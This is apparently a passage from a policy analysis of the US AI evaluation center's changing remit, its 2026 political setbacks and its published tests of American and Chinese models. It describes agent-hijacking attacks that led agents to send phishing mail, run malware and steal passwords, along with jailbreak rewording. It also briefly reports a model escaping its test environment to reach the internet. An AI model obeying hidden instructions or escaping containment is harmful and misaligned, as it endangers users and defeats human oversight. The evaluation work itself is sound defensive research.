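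The clauses on guidelines, agreements, testing and coordination support this reading. The center also stayed in the same agency, and the three risks named in the testing clause are the three that came first in Biden's memorandum. But ARI had lobbied to save the center and wanted Congress to give it more resources, so it had good reason to call the result a continuation. Republicans would have been less likely to fund the center if they thought it was still Biden's safety institute, and ARI also helped its case with them by calling NIST's AI testing a legacy of Trump's first term.

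Writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming moved the government from a vision based on long-term risk and public accountability to one that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The clause on foreign regulation supports this. So does Lutnick's promise that the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, because a neutral tester should not enhance the products it evaluates. In an earlier article, Carvao (2025) noted that Lutnick promised to hold companies to national security standards while also promising that standards would not limit them.

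"Above all" goes too far, however, because only one of the six tasks is plainly promotional and none calls for leniency toward American models. NIST has also long helped companies, and Congress made this an explicit duty in 1988. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the center's job as protecting the private sector from security risks. A tester who finds a flaw and reports it to the company protects the company and usually its customers.

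The continuity reading therefore better describes what the center's staff would do day to day, at least at first. The promotion reading matters more for whether outsiders should believe the center's findings. A foreign government that receives a favorable report on an American model must consider that the same body is supposed to keep foreign rules off that model. The evaluators may have been fair, but the remit gives skeptics a reason to doubt them that did not exist in 2024.

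### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The US government has combined promotion and safety in one agency before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. The same commissioners were responsible for both, and each safety feature they added to the requirements made the stations more expensive and the goal of more nuclear power harder to meet.

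The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor can lose the water that cools its core, and a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests around 1970 at the commission's site in Idaho, much of the emergency water escaped before it reached the model core. The commission had been licensing large reactors that relied on these systems. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules, and critics accused it of playing down its researchers' concerns. The small tests did not prove that a full-size system would fail, but the commission also wanted the reactors built, so people had less reason to trust its reassurances.

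Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Congress did this partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because the oil crisis of 1973 had created demand for an agency that would work on every kind of energy.

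The US center could face a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Suppose its evaluators find that a new American model makes it much easier to attack power grids, while its representatives are telling European officials that Europe's rules for such models are unnecessary. Publishing the finding would help the Europeans' case. The director could avoid this without falsifying anything, by delaying the report, sharing it only with the developer, or spending the next month testing a Chinese model.

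Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, the center cannot license a model or stop its release. A biased judgment by the center could not directly put a dangerous product on the market, as a bad reactor license could. But the center has little to offer besides its findings, so doubts about them would harm it more than they would harm a regulator with legal powers.

Promoting American AI can also give an agency a reason to be strict. American companies will find it harder to sell AI abroad if their models are easy to hijack, so a government that wants exports should want to find such flaws before customers do. This incentive is strongest for flaws that customers would notice and developers can fix cheaply. It is weaker for dangers to people other than the customer, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangers that can only be addressed by delaying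 a release.

The 1974 remedy would be easier to apply here than it was then. A commerce secretary could give the work on foreign regulation to the department's trade officials, who already argue for American companies abroad, and leave the testing clauses unchanged. This would require another announcement but no vote in Congress, although the next secretary could reverse it just as easily.

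## The United States in 2026: new agreements, lost publication and a second new name

The US center began 2026 with a long list of tasks from the AI Action Plan and little money for them. Congress provided $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the center's budget to about $15 million a year, according to Transformer. Its staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, were highly regarded in Washington. The center's remit barely changed during the year, but officials elsewhere in the government made decisions that seemed to fall within it.

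### Four days as director

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else.

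Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The company had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared it a "supply chain risk". Transformer links Burns's removal partly to this hostility. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model, so the government evidently did not doubt the company's technical work.

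A better reason to hesitate over Burns was that he had worked for Anthropic and would have overseen tests of its models and those of its rivals. But the department knew where he had worked when it chose him. It could have asked him to give up any financial interest in the companies, as Ian Hogarth had agreed to do in Britain. Removing Burns also gave other candidates a reason to stay away. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them.

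Chris Fall became director instead. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

### Three more developers

In May the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements were valuable because evaluators can judge a new model much better if they have tested its competitors under similar conditions.

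Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that its testing was continuing. But the public lost an official account of what the companies had agreed to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 9 July briefing for members of Congress, mentions only the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

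### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity in late May. The draft would have asked developers to let the government review their most capable models up to 90 days before public release. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump then postponed the signing because he did not want to hinder American competitiveness, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that he signed a similar order on 2 June, which allowed 30 days for the review.

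*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the best of them.

Under the order, a developer finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities exceed a threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The developer can then release the model to everyone.

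Every step is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing or permit system. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for one afternoon would still comply. But the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, so government testers might have more than 30 days before the public release.

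The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, lead the work. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary "through" the director of NIST. BGR noticed that the May draft had them consult NIST's director directly, so the signed version put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick between NIST and the lead agencies. The order does not mention the US center.

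The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a covered model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Neither the Commerce Department nor NIST is on this list, so the government's main civilian testers have no guaranteed say in which models the process covers.

Daniel Remler, writing for the think tank CNAS (2026), called it "a mystery" that the center was not at least a joint leader, given its experience, and predicted friction between the three agencies in charge. Personal influence may partly explain the choice of agencies. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been in contact with developers for months about potential threats, and gives this as a likely reason his department was also chosen to run a new clearinghouse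 for software flaws.

The NSA was a sensible choice for part of the job. It knows how skilled attackers work, and it can build tests from classified information, which the center cannot use because its remit covers only unclassified evaluations. A classified test is also less likely to end up in a model's training data, where it would inflate the model's score. But these advantages were not a reason to exclude the center from setting the threshold, since some of its staff could have obtained security clearances.

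Under the order, the center kept its agreements with developers, its work on standards, its assessments of foreign models and its tests for biological and chemical risks. It could still run unclassified cyber tests, but a developer that had already gone through the NSA's process might see little point in repeating them. The order provided no new money for any agency. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers did not take part or if the government defined "covered" too narrowly.

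Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum that affected another part of the center's work. The Action Plan had asked the center to help developers protect their technology and to contribute to standards for secure data centers. The memorandum told the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on much the same problems. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this work could include joint testing, but its summary doesn't describe any role for the US center.

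The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the June order as an alternative to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". But the Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's. The main differences are that Trump's order concentrates on cyber risk, puts security agencies and the Treasury in charge, and does not require developers to report anything.

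### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

Cairncross works in the White House, outside the center's formal chain of command, which runs through NIST to the commerce secretary. He was still able to restrict the center's publications without a change to its remit, which does not guarantee a right to publish.

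The instruction came as concern grew that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That risk is a serious argument for keeping some results secret. If the center reports that a new model can break into a common type of server, criminals learn which model to try, and the servers' owners may need weeks to fix the flaw. Developers may also be more open with testers who do not publish.

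These reasons would justify delaying a report or removing sensitive passages, but not stopping reports in general. The administration was also divided. Some officials believed that the June order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

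Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for publication in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American AI, and that the center had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so that American businesses could avoid them. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the agency to work with the center. He asked only that the administration allow the center to publish "to the extent possible".

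Budd's argument is strongest for Chinese open models. Anyone can download and test them, so keeping the center's results secret hides little from an attacker and leaves American customers less informed. The argument is weaker for an unreleased American model whose developer is still fixing a dangerous flaw. A rule that treated these cases differently would meet most of the security concerns. The center did publish some assessments of Chinese models that summer, so the halt was not complete.

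Budd also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, because the sentence that leaves "such a determination" to the director follows one about both the threshold and the sharing of assessments. If Budd is right, an intelligence agency controls the release of the government's most important cyber findings.

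### Who decided about Mythos and Fable

Anthropic had at first given only about 40 organizations access to Mythos because of its hacking capabilities. In the week of the Journal's report, Anthropic released a public version with additional safeguards. Later in June the administration imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access. Export controls legally restrict sending sensitive goods or technology abroad, and companies cannot opt out of them.

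The Commerce Department, which houses the center, formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between people with access to the president. They included Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. The officials who discussed the government's first response included Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls.

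The center played only a minor role. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. On the Monday after the government's first response, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little influence on these events, or on the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

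Outsiders cannot fully test that conclusion, because the center did not publish its results. Fall may have passed on findings that shaped the discussion without anyone crediting his staff. Transformer also wants a stronger center, which may make it quicker to see neglect. But it offers some independent evidence, since the developers' own safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US center found. The UK institute had more than three times as many staff, so the difference may reflect resources as well as influence.

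The controls may also have made it riskier for developers to share models voluntarily. On 2 June Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any intention to license AI models, but within weeks his administration used a different law to take two models off the market. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how this might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. Showing the government a model with strong cyber skills might speed up its approval or give officials a reason to block it. The center needs developers to trust it with unreleased models, but it cannot promise how other officials will use what it learns.

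### A vacancy and a secret framework

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the center alongside that job. The department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

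On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a letter asking for the reasons behind the changes of director, the removal of the agreements from the website and the blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited public reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The evidence is much stronger for Burns, because the department's claim that Fall's appointment was temporary is plausible.

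Khanna's most specific complaint was about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which the Action Plan had directed the center to study. He cited reporting that the center's latest assessments no longer covered this subject. If so, the center had quietly dropped something the Trump administration had added a year before. Budd's and Khanna's letters show that members of both parties wanted the center to publish more of its work, although they valued different parts of it.

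The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalized it in August but had not released it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and it reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

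Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the framework. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, and a hostile state that saw them might learn what the NSA considers dangerous. The framework sets out how companies and the government should deal with each other. Participating companies presumably know its terms, so secrecy mainly keeps the terms from Congress, smaller developers and the public. Officials could publish the rules on access and confidentiality while withholding the threshold.

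The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much of its old job the center still has. In July Transformer noted reports that the center would play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards for AI models. The framework may have given it that part, but nobody outside the process can check without the text. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary agreement. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

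### A new word for AI

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new term applies to websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but not to statutes. By the following afternoon, NIST had updated *Super intelligence*, its general page on AI since 2017. The center took its current name that autumn, by early November at the latest.

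Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition in Trump's order, which covers whatever an existing statute counts as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, so it probably includes spam filters.

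The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). That deadline fell on 28 November. If the definition limits "Super Intelligence" to the most powerful systems, a remit that uses the term might no longer cover the smaller models that the center now tests.

For now, the new name mostly causes confusion. Giella found both terms in use on federal websites in early December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that the next Congress would do the same. Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy". A technical body now has a politically loaded term in its name, and a future Democratic president would have an obvious reason to remove it.

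The name also fits the remit badly. Most specialists would expect a center for superintelligence to study AI that might escape human control, but the remit does not mention that risk.

After the order, Trump announced a new group on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The group was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge moved AI policy further from the Commerce Department, and the center now had another powerful group to persuade.

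### Did anything change except the vocabulary?

Apart from the new term for AI, the remit NIST now publishes lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's June 2025 statement, in the same sequence. It does not include the tasks from the Action Plan or any reference to the June order.

The remit still requires the center to coordinate with the "Department of Defense", which suggests that the text received little attention. Trump had made "Department of War" an official alternative name in September 2025 and uses it in his own orders.

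The center's position had changed far more than its remit.

| Task in the remit | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Act as industry's primary point of contact for testing | Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed the framework for early access |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers | Three new agreements in May; the department removed their description |
| Lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Testing continued, but the NSA's classified process took the lead on cyber risk |
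| Assess American and foreign systems | Assessments continued, with restrictions on publication from June |
| Look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Recent reports reportedly left out propaganda and censorship |
| Coordinate with other agencies | NIST had a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, in a process led by others |

The center was displaced more than its remit was narrowed. Comparing only the two remits would suggest that 2026 was an uneventful year for it. Theories of agency drift also fit the case imperfectly, because the evaluators had not pursued aims of their own and no rival party had taken over the government. Officials in the same administration wanted different things, and those with a security or Treasury role had more influence than the department that housed the center.

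### Reporting to the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported another change that is not in the remit. Two former government officials said the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They knew of continuing conversations about the arrangement, so it may not have been settled. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

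Critics worry that the White House could tone down findings or hold them back to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work for the public. Even without falsifying a test, officials could delay an awkward result by asking for a second round of checks until the model was already on sale, or could tell evaluators to test something else first.

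The opposing view is that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps money. This argument is reasonable because in June, people in the White House decided what would happen to Anthropic's models with little apparent help from the center. Evaluators who report directly to those people would have a better chance of explaining what a test does and does not prove. Being part of NIST had protected the center from some political pressure but had not given it much influence.

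The British institute's experience gives the optimists some support. Its technology chief advised the prime minister for much of 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and Andy Burnham made its warning about faster AI development public. It also had far more money than the center. The Associated Press put the center's budget at about an eighth of the institute's, while Transformer, which also counted the loan, put the share at a little more than a sixth.

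But the British relationship was public and the institute kept publishing, while White House officials had already restricted the center's reports and refused to release the framework. Publishing a report makes political interference riskier, because other researchers can repeat the tests and ask why the government reached a different answer. In 1953 scientists could defend Allen Astin partly because the Bureau of Standards had published its battery results. Outside scientists would find it harder to defend the center's staff over a finding they had never seen.

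The promised benefits had not appeared by the time of the Associated Press story. The center's allocation was still $10 million, it still had no permanent director, and it had lost staff. Trump could appoint a director, but a lasting budget increase would need Congress.

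## What was tested and published under each remit, 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and July 2026, the US center published at least seven test reports on named AI models, three of them jointly with the UK institute. The first two covered tests for dangerous abilities in new American models. The other five were about Chinese models, and most measured how far those models trailed American ones. No version of the center's remit required it to stop reporting on American models.

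### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Both companies let US AISI and UK AISI test the models before release. The institutes then published two short summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each with a longer technical report.

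The Sonnet tests covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes them as "separate but complementary", because each institute ran its own. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the evaluators gave the model specialist research software for the biology tests. The group thought the results showed "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. US AISI used a second language model to grade answers in the safeguard tests. Poor grading can make the results unreliable, so US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how they developed the grader and what instructions they gave it.

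The institutes tested o1 on biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. The third domain was the closest either report came to covering loss of control, because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. The institutes again tested independently but worked together on methods and interpretation, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

Both developers received findings before release, but the public results came four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's. Only the American results from Sonnet's biology tests were published, so the British were the more secretive of the two in 2024, at least on biology.

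### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025

The center's next major test report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The center used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), including some that were public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

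| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber skills | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less, on average, for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as American frontier models |
| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models |
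| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Hijacked agents in the center's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. For the jailbreaking test, evaluators reworded harmful requests using a common technique for avoiding refusals.

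Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one foreign company, DeepSeek, so they don't support a conclusion that broad. A French or South Korean model might have resisted hijacking well. The security findings are still useful to anyone considering building a product on DeepSeek.

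In December the center published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi solved 40 percent of one public set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. Kimi had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1.

This second report explains the political test more fully. Evaluators asked questions in four languages and measured the share of the party's talking points that each answer agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese but 7 percent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. These results suggest that an English-only test would have missed most of the problem. CAISI, as the center was then called, put the same questions to GPT-5 for comparison.

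### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered capabilities and cost. Its main conclusion was that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

To get that figure, the center used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The center applied it to models instead of students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

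V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The lag in months comes from checking when American models reached a score like V4 Pro's.

"Eight months behind" is an average across subjects, so it may not describe the skill a particular user cares about. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

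Private tests mattered a good deal in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models that were about two months old. Those figures may overstate its performance, either because DeepSeek reported the benchmarks that suited it or because public test questions were in its training data. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

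V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it excludes money spent on tasks that either model failed. Still, a center that cared only about promoting American AI would hardly have made V4 Pro's cost advantage a key finding, especially after Lutnick had advertised the opposite result seven months earlier.

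### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, July 2026

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general capabilities, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards. The center downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, but about six months behind American models overall and four months behind in cyber skills.

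| Benchmark (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: finding hidden strings by hacking | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted the center's own automated attacks for longer than other open models, though not as long as the American models. Its safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help build an attack when the request didn't sound malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Graders did not check whether the answers were correct, so the biology test measured willingness to help rather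 than dangerous knowledge.

The center tested the models with the safeguards users would get, so the American models had their companies' extra filters and GLM-5.2 had none. The test compares the products fairly, but it is a poor measure of how well the companies trained their models. People who download an open model can also strip out its refusals, so its safeguards offer limited protection even if they score well.

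For the capability tests, by contrast, the center used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters turned off. The public cannot get these versions, so the center still had special access to American models in 2026. It also published the three models' hacking scores in a report about a Chinese model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and the ones they ran all covered cyber skills.

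On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did this in 20 of 41 tasks on average. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives their average score as 76.2 percent. The joint report put GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on the same benchmark, slightly above the 21.4 percent the center had published six days earlier. Small differences between models on this test therefore mean little.

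The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows a threat to small, badly protected companies more than to well-defended ones.

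In August, an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes the researcher's view that the model would pursue a goal "by any means necessary". The joint report had found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but a test of cyber skills provides little evidence of what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

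### What entered the reports and what left

In the table, "autonomy" means research on whether a model could act outside human control or speed up AI development. Research on whether a model could hack on its own counts as "cyber".

| Report | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | Autonomy | Safeguards | Political content | Cost or adoption | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Nov. 2024 (joint) | Yes | Biology | Partly, through software tests | Yes | No | No | Main subject |
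| o1, Dec. 2024 (joint) | Yes | Biology | Partly, through AI development tests | No | No | No | Main subject |
| DeepSeek, Sept. 2025 | Yes | General science only | No | Yes | Yes | Both | For comparison |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec. 2025 | Yes | General science only | No | No | Yes | Adoption | For comparison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | General science only | No | No | No | Cost | For comparison |
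| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Willingness to answer biology questions | No | Yes | No | No | For comparison |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (joint) | Yes | No | No | Cyber only | No | No | For comparison |

Cyber is the only subject covered in every report. The remit has always included biosecurity too, but the center has published no detailed test of dangerous biological capabilities since its test of o1. The center continued to test software skills after 2024, but to compare countries' progress rather than to assess whether a model could accelerate AI research. The DeepSeek report added political content and adoption, as the AI Action Plan had requested, but by May 2026 the center's reports no longer covered either.

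### What stopped in June 2026

The Associated Press was too sweeping when it wrote, five months after the reported instruction to pause public reports, that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News). The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, according to NIST (2026), and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and two newer pieces of guidance under the center's current name. One is the draft on measuring uplift. The other covers preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, a subject much closer to loss of control than anything in the 2026 model reports.

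Reports on Chinese models don't seem to have slowed down either. The center published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model's release, compared with 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking the previous autumn. It published its Kimi K3 assessment a week after that model's release.

The last report devoted to an American model was on o1, 18 months before the June instruction. NIST's list omits at least the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so it can't prove that there were no later reports devoted to American models. But Senator Ted Budd's letter defending the center's right to publish suggests there were none, since the only two test reports he cited were about DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd).

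If the instruction permanently blocked any reports, outsiders have never seen them. Those reports would most likely be about American models, because officials were then designing a classified process for testing them. The published record is also consistent with a short pause that officials lifted for Chinese models in July.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained about the loss of findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The June instruction can't have started this change, because the V4 Pro report had left those findings out more than five weeks earlier. That report also left out safeguards, so the center may have just wanted to publish quickly. The GLM-5.2 report is stronger evidence of a decision to drop political content, because it covered safeguards again but still left political content out. The center's remit still includes "malign foreign influence", and its staff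 may still be running these tests without publishing them. Khanna asked Lutnick whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

Japan's institute has started to publish the kind of test it once planned to leave to others. On 30 October it released its own evaluation of GLM-5.3, in which the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

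### The UK institute's published work

UK AISI kept publishing results for named American models. In early 2025 it said its testing covered cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. Its later publications included its research agenda and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up" from earlier frontier models. The institute then tested GPT-5.5. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on the institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on one problem that might take a human expert 12 hours. It completed a simulation called "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, but no model completed a second simulation, of an industrial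 control system.

The same two models ranked in the same order on the US center's hacking challenges, scoring 70.5 and 65.6 percent. Each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the gap could easily be chance. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench. Results from two government bodies using different tests give a much better picture of these models than either body's results alone, and outsiders can compare them only because both bodies published their scores.

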